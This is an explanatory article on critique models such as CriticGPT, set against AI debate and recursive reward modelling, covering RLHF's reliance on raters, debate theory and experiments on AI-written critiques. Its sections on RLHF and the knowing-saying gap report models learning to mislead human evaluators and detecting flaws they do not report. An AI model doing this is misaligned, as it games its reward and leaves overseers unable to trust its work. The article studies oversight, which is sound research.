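# Critique models such as CriticGPT as the part of AI debate that came into use

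## What are critique models and AI debate?

A critique model, or critic, is an AI system that writes comments on flaws in another system's answer to help a person judge it. Each comment that points out a specific flaw is a critique. OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a critic for code, in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), and AI code reviewers now do similar work on a large scale. In debate, an older and more elaborate idea, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. Researchers proposed both methods to address a weakness in how companies train AI assistants: the training depends on people noticing mistakes.

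### Training on human ratings

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The model then produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors, acting as raters, ranked them. The researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate model that gives higher scores to answers that raters would prefer. In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. The reward model scores answers in place of the raters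 because paying people to score every one would cost too much.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

RLHF works because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, and it weakens when judging becomes hard too. A reward model learns what raters approve of, so if raters overlook a certain kind of error, answers with that error earn the same reward as correct ones. To measure this effect, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small open models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. They then asked people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. After RLHF, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but the share of correct programs barely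 rose. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose by 18.3 points on programming and from 41.0% to 65.1% on reading questions.

The programming half of the experiment shows the mechanism most clearly. In a pilot, evaluators had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own. To imitate such hurried checking, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests but still contained errors and were harder to read. Raters with more time would presumably let fewer errors through, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large company's training. But as long as raters miss some errors, training should still push the model toward programs whose errors they miss.

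Accepting a wrong answer also does more harm than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that a false positive teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer. OpenAI said it built CriticGPT partly because ChatGPT's remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot as the model becomes more accurate.

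Scalable oversight means methods for judging AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the underlying problem as giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time. The problem does not arise for every task. Automated tests can check many programs, and a numerical answer in mathematics is either right or wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes these checkable rewards as one of the main drivers of recent progress. But no automatic test can show whether a policy report is sound, and code can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

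### Debate and its relatives

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

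Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one agent has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. A complete comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, prices, the season and much else, but the debate follows a single line of argument, and the judge has to assess only the points on that line. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good but can count the score after two champions have played the game to the end.

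This favours the truth only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie in the debate game, which is the three authors' central claim. If so, an agent that gives a false answer is easy to beat, and training should push both agents towards honesty. They treated the claim as an empirical question and offered only a small first experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

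Debate in this sense is a way to train a model. After training, the model can answer directly, without a debate. AI researchers also use the word for groups of models that discuss a question and vote on the result, and Elasky and colleagues distinguish the two uses. Here it always means an argument before a judge.

To find out whether the opponent matters, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system or person argues for an answer before a judge and nobody argues back. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, treating consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Their judges, who had not read the story being argued about, picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies. That gap may overstate the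 benefit of debate, because such a consultant is probably an easy baseline to beat, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a chatbot user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a different approach, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It trains AI assistants to help people evaluate AI systems, and further assistants to help evaluate those assistants. For example, a person training a model to write fantasy novels would need help from models that summarise the plot or check character development, and each of those jobs is easier to judge than a whole novel. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the paper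 that introduced CriticGPT, described critique as only the first step of this scheme.

### A critique at work

In OpenAI's published example of CriticGPT, the task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses to open anything outside the directory "/safedir". The task comes from an experiment with 47 programmers, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). On this task, 12% of the participants with an AI assistant wrote secure code, compared with 29% of those without one. Each percentage represents only about four people, so the comparison proves little by itself. Many of the failures occurred because the assistant's code often checked only whether the path began with "/safedir".

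ChatGPT made a version of the same mistake. Its function first converts the requested path into a full path from the top of the file system, using a Python command called `abspath`. It then applies this test:

`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):`

The function opens a file only if its path starts with "/safedir". But `startswith()` compares only characters, so "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" also passes the test, and the function opens a file in a different directory. CriticGPT commented on this line that the test is insecure: "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly." A symlink is a file system entry that points to a file somewhere else, so a link inside "/safedir" can lead out of it.

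The comment recommends using `commonpath` or some more robust method instead. The Python documentation shows the difference on the paths "/usr/lib" and "/usr/local/lib". A character-by-character comparison gives "/usr/l" as their shared beginning, which isn't a directory, while `commonpath` gives "/usr". The critique is right about both flaws, but switching to `commonpath` would stop only the trick with similar names. Symlinks would still work because `abspath` tidies the text of a path without following links.

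Programmers make this mistake in released software too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a security notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records a flaw of the same kind, rated high severity, in a program that gives AI models access to files.

Two common measures of a critic are precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports. If the similar names and the symlinks are the only real flaws in the example function, CriticGPT's comment scores 100% on both. A more cautious critic that mentioned only the similar names would still have 100% precision, but its recall would be 50%. A critic that reported both real flaws and two imaginary ones would have 100% recall and 50% precision.

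A hallucinated bug is a flaw that a critique reports but the code doesn't have, such as the claim that the test lets "/safedir/../etc/passwd" through, when `abspath` shortens that path to "/etc/passwd" and the test rejects it. A nitpick is true but too minor to be useful, such as the remark that "/safedir" is already a full path and needs no conversion. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, so higher recall tends to come with lower precision.

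### The same code with and without help

Without help, a rater sees the task and about a dozen lines of tidy Python, including a note that the code checks whether the file is within the safe directory. The function appears to work when the rater tries it, since it opens a file in "/safedir" but not "/etc/passwd". A rater who stops after two simple tests, as Wen's evaluators tended to, will probably approve it.

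With a critique, the rater sees the same code with one line highlighted and a reason to distrust it. The rater can check that claim instead of searching for a flaw, and the check takes a couple of minutes. The rater makes a directory called "/safedir_old", puts a file in it and sees whether the function opens the file. But nobody defends the code, so if the critic had made the false claim about "/etc/passwd" instead, the rater would have had to find out without help that it was false.

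In a debate, one agent would defend the function and another would attack it. The attacker might first raise "/safedir_old", and the defender might reply that no such directory exists on this server. Replies to a critique, and replies to those replies, are called rebuttals. The attacker could answer that the task forbids access to any file outside "/safedir", regardless of what is on the server now, and then raise the symlinks. If the attacker made the false claim about "/etc/passwd", the defender would have a strong incentive to show why it is wrong. Debate gives the judge more information but also more to read, some of it written by an agent that is rewarded in training for successfully defending bad code.

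In theory, then, debate offers the rater a protection that a lone critique lacks. When McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT, they wrote that a single step of critique may be substantially weaker than consultancy or debate. Yet critique came into use and debate did not. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2025 an AI reviewer was checking every proposed code change inside OpenAI. The reviewer was a successor to CriticGPT, which the paper describes as unsuitable for deployment in practice. Debate was still a research programme that year. Buhl and colleagues listed open problems that researchers would have to solve before debate training could support a strong argument that an AI system is safe. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one researcher estimated that debate would need the kind of investment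 that RLHF already receives before it could compete.

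## Which parts of debate does a critique keep?

In a critique, one model answers, another objects, and a person decides, much like a debate that stops early. Whether this counts as a part of debate depends on what else a debate needs. The game that Irving and colleagues designed has five parts, and CriticGPT keeps only some of them.

| Part of debate | How it works in debate | CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|
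| An opponent who looks for flaws | Each agent attacks the other's answer | Kept: the critic attacks the answer |
| A defender who may reply | The agent under attack can respond to each objection | Dropped |
| A zero-sum reward | One agent gains what the other loses | Dropped: the critic earns reward for critiques that raters rank highly |
| A verdict that trains the models | The judge's decision is the reward | Planned but not tested |
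| Repetition over rounds | The agents take turns up to a limit | Dropped: the exchange ends after one critique |

### The opponent

Irving and colleagues wanted the two agents to be about equally strong, because a much stronger agent could tell lies its opponent couldn't refute. They therefore let one model play both sides. CriticGPT comes close to this, because McAleese and colleagues started it from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) as the ChatGPT versions in their study. The critic should therefore know roughly what the answerer knows.

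However, a debate pursues one objection as far as necessary, while a critique raises several and pursues none of them. One sound objection is enough to win a debate, and an agent that abandons its argument for another admits defeat. CriticGPT commented on four passages per answer on average, and raters gave it credit for covering every serious problem.

A debater can also agree with its opponent, or resign when it has nothing more to say, but a critic cannot always do so. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues built the closest predecessor of CriticGPT in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect, and used a separate score to decide whether to ask for one.

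### The reward and the verdict

Critique differs from debate most in the reward. In the formal game in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first player's reward is the probability that the judge accepts its case, and the second player's reward is one minus that probability. An objection that lowers the probability of acceptance from 90% to 30% therefore shifts 0.6 of the reward from the first player to the second.

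CriticGPT competes with other critiques rather than with the answerer, and its reward does not depend on what happens to the answer. Raters ranked four critiques of the same code, shown side by side, by overall quality, and McAleese and colleagues used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF. The answerer is not penalized when a critique succeeds and is not trained to withstand the next one.

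When a critic has no defender to answer it, rewarding it for good critiques is probably safer than giving it a zero-sum reward for winning. A critic rewarded for every answer it discredited would gain from false objections whenever raters believed them. Without a defender to expose such objections, the raters have to catch them, and the form they filled in for CriticGPT asked whether each critique contained a nitpick or a fake problem.

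The critic is still rewarded for what raters approve of, so it may learn to write comments that only sound right. Daniel Filan raised this worry with Jan Leike, who worked on both recursive reward modelling and CriticGPT, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Leike called it an important and valid concern. He suggested, as one test, training a deceptive model on purpose to see whether the oversight method catches it.

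CriticGPT faced human adversaries during training. For most of the training data, contractors deliberately planted bugs in code so that it would be known whether a critic found them. The contractors could consult a critic while they worked, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtler, but the setup does not show what would happen if the answerer itself learned, over many rounds of training, which errors the critic tends to miss.

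McAleese and colleagues intended to keep the verdict. They hoped that raters who had read critiques would score ChatGPT's answers more accurately, and that training on those scores would improve ChatGPT. They did not test whether it improved, because comparing models trained with and without critiques would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that it might not, because critics could bring consistent biases of their own into the ratings.

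AI code reviewers are further from debate on this point. A programmer reads their comments to fix a particular program, and no model has to learn from them.

### What a limited judge can settle

The 2018 debate paper also gives a theoretical reason for wanting more than one round. It comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. The agents, in contrast, have unlimited computing power. The more moves the agents make before H decides, the harder the questions that H can settle:

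| What the judge reads | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| The question and an answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| The question, an answer and one objection | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The question and n alternating moves, for a fixed n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| The question and a number of moves that grows polynomially with its length | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE |

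The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula in the third row means that there is an answer x for which the judge still says yes, whatever objection y the opponent makes.

P contains the problems that the judge can solve without help. The judge may be unable to find a solution to a problem in NP but can check one. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding such a route can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick.

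Allowing one objection lets a judge assess a further kind of question, such as whether a program has a configuration in which no input of a certain length makes it crash. The judge cannot verify a proposed configuration by trying every input. But an opponent who knows of an input that causes a crash can name it, and the judge can check the objection by running the program once.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. Irving and colleagues proved that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a suitable polynomial-time judge. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

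Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a long exchange helps a weak judge. Say Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She must also state how many there are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, then her count for the upper half must be wrong, and Bob says so. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks the false one. After about twenty such steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A critic allowed only one comment could give the correct total, 78,498, but the judge would have to count the primes to confirm it.

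In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues place critiques in the same hierarchy. A model that imitates human solutions can reach only P. Training on human evaluations reaches NP or its mirror image, co-NP, where the judge can check a proof that the answer is no. An answer followed by a critique reaches Σ₂P or its mirror image, Π₂P. They write that the standard hardest problem in Σ₂P is essentially to decide whether there is an answer with no recognisable critique. People therefore only have to recognise a good critique. To go one level higher, they would train a model to critique critiques and ask people to judge the result.

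The formula requires the answer to survive every possible objection, and one critique can stand in for all of them only if the critic always finds the best objection. An answer is sound if such a critic has no valid objection to it, but a real critic that finds none may have missed one. Irving and colleagues stress that the complexity classes are only analogies and that they do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

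Later work made the model of debate more realistic. In their slides on *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that human judgement is noisy and expensive and that real debaters have limited computing power. They show that for any problem a program can solve in T steps, even a program that uses random numbers, an honest debater using on the order of T log T steps is significantly more likely to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large the problem is. This guarantee depends on the opponent repeatedly asking about smaller and smaller parts of the computation, so it does not apply to a single critique.

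### When one objection is enough

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that should create a list of n separate lists. The version with a planted bug creates one list and repeats it n times. According to the critique, all the entries refer to the same list, so editing one changes them all. A rater can confirm this in a few seconds by creating three lists, adding an item to the first and seeing it appear in the other two. If the user needs separate lists, the code's author has no good reply, so a second round of debate would add nothing.

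*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, can be seen as a debate about who wins. Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. A model claims that White can force a win by first moving the king to d6. A critic objects that Black can then hold the draw by moving its king to d8, where it faces White's king.

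The objection is wrong, though it sounds expert. White pushes the pawn to e6, Black's king returns to e8, and White pushes the pawn to e7. Black's only legal move is then king to f7, and White's king moves to d7, protecting the square where the pawn will become a queen. The critic could still try a different move for Black, such as king to c8 instead of e8, and the defender would need to answer that too.

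If all three pieces are moved one row towards White's side of the board, the game is a draw. The model makes the same claim and the critic makes the same objection, but this time the critic is right. A rater who knows only the rules of chess cannot tell the good objection from the bad one by reading them, and needs to see someone play the moves that follow.

This problem also arises outside games. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater claims it can reverse the hash function that Bitcoin relies on, which is designed to be practically impossible to reverse. The opponent says the method would fail 5% of the time at a step that has to run thousands of times. The first debater replies that it never fails. The opponent then supplies a file of test inputs and predicts that the program will either fail on one of them or take more than an hour. The first debater hands over the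 code, it doesn't work, and the opponent wins. After the first objection, a layperson would have had only two conflicting, confident statements to choose between, but the later moves produced a test that anyone could run.

Many bugs found in code review are easy to demonstrate, but Leike noted on AXRP that people usually describe what a program should do in everyday language, which leaves room for dispute about whether something is a bug. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) presents a critique of a critique as a possible remedy for this difficulty, and debate as a similar proposal. How much a single critique loses compared with debate therefore depends on how many of its objections a rater can check alone.

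### Where critique models came from

The debate paper already contains the idea of a critique model. Irving and colleagues begin with tasks that people can demonstrate, then move on to tasks that people can only judge. They then imagine a system that both gives answers and points out flaws in them. Its criticisms may also be flawed, so they need criticism too, and so on. In this account, debate is the natural limit of the series, and a critique is an early stage of it.

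By 2022, Irving was using the word "debate" even more broadly. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he described debate in the most general sense as "just the idea of having models that are critiquing themselves". He was fairly confident that such models would come and less confident about the details. He and his colleagues, then at DeepMind, had not yet built long, multi-round debates. They had trained one model to find questions that made another, fixed model misbehave, which he called a very primitive example of the self-play in debate. CriticGPT would count as debate in this sense, but so would almost any arrangement in which models check their own work, and the argument that honesty wins a debate does not apply to all of them.

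OpenAI's researchers described the origins of critique models differently. Saunders and colleagues named three earlier proposals for using AI to help people evaluate AI: debate, recursive reward modelling and amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers into a training example for the model. In June 2022, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) traced the work on critiques to debate and recursive reward modelling. Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) said the company's main direction was based on recursive reward modelling and listed the critique model as an example.

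Leike took the same view in his 2023 interview, where he described a critique model as the simplest kind of assistant and the next step up from RLHF. McAleese and colleagues also treated critique as a step in recursive reward modelling, but did not know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critique would work for this purpose.

These proposals are closely related, so it is hard to assign critique to only one of them. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Leike and colleagues consider recursive reward modelling a form of amplification and allow for a version in which the agents are copies of one model playing against each other. The complexity analogy does not distinguish debate from recursive reward modelling either, because according to Saunders and colleagues, n steps of each correspond to level n of the hierarchy.

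Two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modelling differ in what people have to judge. In the two-step debate that Saunders and colleagues describe, people judge only whether a critique is valid, and the answerer learns to give answers that attract no valid critique. In two-step recursive reward modelling, people judge the critique and then use it to judge the answer. For the function that was supposed to open only files in "/safedir", a rater in the two-step debate would decide whether the comment about similar directory names was correct, and if it was, the answerer would lose. In recursive reward modelling, the rater would read the comment and then grade the function, perhaps after noticing another problem or deciding that the flaw was minor. OpenAI planned to use CriticGPT in the second way.

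Automated code review also has a history separate from debate. McAleese and colleagues cite two systems, from 2018 and 2022, that used deep learning to review code written by people. Both were meant to improve the code, not to supervise an AI system, and the first dates from the same year as the proposals for debate and recursive reward modelling. Software companies have reason to want such tools even if they don't know about scalable oversight, so the spread of AI code reviewers is weak evidence that debate partly succeeded. CriticGPT is a clearer case because OpenAI's scalable oversight team built it to help raters.

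"Fragment of debate" accurately describes what a rater reads, which is an answer and an objection without the rest of the argument. Applied to the history, the phrase is an interpretation, since the people who built CriticGPT mostly placed it in recursive reward modelling. It is misleading about the training, which differs from debate in more than the number of rounds. In its experiments on debate, the research group Arcadia Alignment counts an answer, one critique and a judgement as a debate protocol, and treats a rebuttal as an optional extra round. But its critic aims to lower the answerer's score, and its answerer aims to give answers that survive the critic. OpenAI could have turned CriticGPT into this shortest kind of debate without adding any replies, but it would have had to change what it rewarded and train the answerer as well.

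## Did the first critique models help people find flaws?

They did, although the evidence comes from an easy task. In 2022, two years before CriticGPT, Saunders and colleagues trained models to critique short summaries and gave the critiques to people looking for flaws. With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws and more often noticed flaws hidden on purpose. The study also found signs that a model can detect flaws it does not explain, which would limit how much any critic can help.

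### Training by imitation

Each question asked for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web pages, mostly news. Raters wrote more than 6,000 questions and sample summaries for about 2,000 of these texts.

In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does all the work himself. The narrator ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", a character from a video game, but the summary misses this clue. The same model learned to do several linked tasks:

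| Task | What the model produces | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | A summary | The story is set in a medieval kingdom |
| Judge the answer | Yes or no: does it have a flaw? | Yes |
| Critique the answer | A comment on one flaw | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | Yes or no: is it valid and helpful? | Yes |
| Refine the answer | A new summary that deals with the critique | The kingdom is in the video game Minecraft |

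The models learned all of this by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Raters did each task, and the models learned to predict what the raters had written. For the summaries, the training data included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. The same model learned both to answer and to critique, so the critic had access to whatever the answerer had learned. But a model that imitates raters is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have thought of.

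For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the probability the model assigned to "yes" as a score. One score estimated how likely an answer was to have a flaw, and another estimated how likely a critique was to be helpful.

### The experiment with raters

For each question, Saunders and colleagues collected three summaries. The model wrote one, and a rater wrote an honest one and then a misleading one, with a serious flaw that readers would take a long time to notice. Two raters examined each summary, one with help from the model and one without. None of these six raters had seen the text before. They had to write as many different critiques as they could, with no time limit.

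The raters with help saw up to eight critiques written by the model, ranked from best to worst by the model's own helpfulness score. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

Raters without help criticised 54% of the model-written summaries, and raters with help criticised 78%. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a scale of 1 to 7. Most of the additional critiques concerned minor flaws, especially missing information, but raters with help also found more major and critical flaws.

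In an earlier trial, raters wrote an average of 0.74 critiques per summary on their own, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. They spent about six minutes on each summary in all three cases, so the model critiques did not save time.

### Why the researchers planted flaws

More critiques and lower ratings do not prove that raters judged the summaries more accurately, because a rater who believed every suggestion would also write more critiques and give lower ratings. Nobody can tell a false critique of a good summary from a true critique of a bad one using these numbers alone.

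The misleading summaries solve this problem because each has at least one flaw known to the researchers in advance. The rater who wrote each summary also wrote a critique of its intended flaw, and later checked whether other raters had found that flaw and whether their other critiques were valid.

| Result for misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
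| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first two percentages each have a standard error of five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point difference. The share of valid critiques also suggests that raters did not accept suggestions blindly. In a separate comparison, raters had found the model's critiques substantially less helpful than human ones, so blind acceptance should have lowered that share noticeably.

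Raters with help also wrote more invalid critiques, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2 without help, because they wrote more critiques overall at almost the same level of accuracy. Even when shown eight suggestions, they missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike credited Saunders with the idea of planting flaws and recommended it as a general way to test scalable oversight. A good test needs a realistic task that people cannot easily judge, but it also needs a known right answer. Planting a flaw in a realistic answer meets both requirements, because the researchers know the altered version is worse even if they cannot judge the original.

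People in Leike's audience raised two weaknesses of the method. One asked whether the planted flaws were easier to find than the model's own, and Leike agreed that people may plant flaws that are not very difficult to find. Another pointed out that an evaluator might learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself. Leike said this could be hard to rule out. He described the benefit of critiques so far as fairly subtle.

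### Do more critiques mean better judgements?

In RLHF, raters have to say which answer is better, and finding flaws is only part of that. Saunders and colleagues first tried to test directly whether critiques help raters make this choice. They asked raters to compare answers with and without critiques, and treated the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the truth. Critiques written by people made a rater significantly more accurate, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers gave up on this test because it required much more work from raters to show any effect.

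The researchers also tested whether critiques helped models improve their own summaries. Large models wrote better summaries after reading a critique, particularly when they chose the most promising of several, while small models did not. Large models also improved when the researchers simply asked for a better summary. Asking for eight such rewrites and keeping the best may have worked better than using critiques.

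Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper with two others, had worked with OpenAI's alignment team. He thought the study was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI on a realistic task. He considered the planted flaws its cleanest test. He was less impressed by the improved summaries, which beat the originals only about 60% of the time, a margin he thought small enough that something other than good critiques could explain it. He considered the work a promising early sign, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work in practice.

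The task is a large part of the reason for caution. According to OpenAI, people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries, so they do not depend on help in the way that scalable oversight assumes. Critiques might help more on harder tasks, where people miss more flaws, or they might help less, because raters would find the critiques harder to check.

Saunders and colleagues also had no objective standard for a good summary. Two raters comparing the same pair of answers agreed only about 75% of the time, and raters agreed no more often about pairs of critiques. If people want different things from a summary, any summary may have flaws by someone's standard.

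### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A critic can help only with flaws it describes. People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but may struggle to explain why a particular photograph shows a cat rather than a dog. If a model has the same difficulty with flawed answers, it may detect a flaw without being able to point it out to a rater.

To look for this problem, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and bad answers, and critiquing them. These abilities are hard to compare directly because they produce different things. The researchers therefore measured how much each one helps to get a good answer:

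1. For generation, the model writes one answer, which serves as the baseline.
2. For discrimination, the model writes two answers and keeps the one that its own score rates as less likely to have a flaw.
3. For critique, the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges how valid and severe the critiques are, and the answer with the less serious critique wins.

Raters then compare the chosen answer with the baseline. If the baseline is one of two answers, a method that always chooses the better one wins only 75% of these comparisons, because half the time the baseline is the better answer and the comparison is a tie, which counts as half a win. With N answers to choose from, the maximum win rate is 1 − 1/(2N).

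Suppose the model's score picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, and the critiques lead a person to the better one 70% of the time. Discrimination then has a win rate of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65%, and critique has a win rate of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60%. The gap between them is five percentage points. A positive gap means the model is better at detecting poor answers than at explaining to a person what is wrong with them.

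On AXRP, Leike explained why the size of the gap matters for safety. If a model hides malicious code in a program, a critic built from the same model should be able to detect it, and will probably report it if the gap is small. A large gap would be very worrying, because the people overseeing the model would never learn of many problems that it can detect.

This reasoning assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever the model can detect. Leike thought it should, since the training can adjust every part of the model. In an idealised case where a single neuron indicates whether code is bad, each example could rule out about half of the remaining neurons, so about 30 examples would be enough to find that neuron among a billion. Leike said real models do not work this way, and used the calculation only to argue that the amount of data need not be enormous.

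### What the comparison found

On the summaries, models were better at discrimination than at critique, and this gap stayed about the same as models became larger. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers had fewer obvious flaws, but their ability to discriminate improved as well. OpenAI called reducing the gap an important priority for its alignment research.

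Saunders and colleagues also tested models on artificial tasks whose answers a program could check. The gap was positive for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every part of a formula holds. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice questions about a text. The gap may have shrunk in larger models for most of the artificial tasks, but it grew for the multiple-choice questions.

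The gap can be negative, even though a model should not be able to explain flaws it cannot detect, because the critic gets help that the discriminator does not. Suppose a model answers that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629. The critic can guess that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, and the checking program confirms it. The program would have rejected a wrong guess without penalizing the critic. With summaries, a person does the checking. This help is a real advantage of involving people, but it can make the measured gap smaller than the true difference between what a model detects and what it explains.

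The measured gap may also be too large, because a discriminator can learn that summaries in a certain style tend to be poor and mark one down without detecting any particular flaw in it. The positive gap on summaries is therefore consistent with the model detecting flaws it did not explain, but does not prove that it could have named them.

People chose better answers when they saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, but they still seem to have chosen less well than the discriminator did.

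The researchers then removed the person and let the model's helpfulness score decide whether a critique succeeded, as in a simple version of two-step debate. They used the score to choose between honest and misleading summaries. Generating more critiques and keeping the best one made the choice more accurate, but never as accurate as the model's direct judgement of the summaries. This suggested that simple debate training would work less well than ordinary RLHF on this task. It also gave a reason to keep people involved, because they can use several imperfect critiques even when a model cannot yet score them reliably.

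These results may not carry over to problems that people have trouble judging. A discriminator trained on raters' judgements will miss a security vulnerability that no rater knows about, but a critic might still describe it well enough for a rater to confirm it. CriticGPT provided some evidence that critics can do better than discriminators. McAleese and colleagues found that in the 10% of cases where the discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. They left further study of this gap to future work.

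### Later evidence on the gap

More recent studies have compared models' outputs with their internal activations. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of one step with a wrong number. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to detect the error. Given one correct and one altered problem, the best probes rated the altered one as more likely to contain an error more than 98% of the time.

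The models' statements were far less informative. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave almost only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often with both. The probe could detect an error, but it could not predict whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer either, and a useful critique has to do both. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model could use it to write a critique.

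Two other studies found a similar mismatch. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), internal activations predicted which errors a model could correct, but its stated confidence and its verdict on its own answer did not. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from mistakes inserted into their reasoning and reached the right answer without mentioning the mistakes. Both results make it plausible that a model detects some errors that it doesn't mention, though neither measures how many flaws a modern critic would leave out of a requested critique.

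Models may fail to report some errors because of how researchers present them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models leave mistakes in their own output that they catch in someone else's text. Adding "Wait" after a mistake prompted models to correct it, so they already had the ability. A critic reads the answer as someone else's text from the start, so getting a model to report an error may be easier than getting it to correct one while writing.

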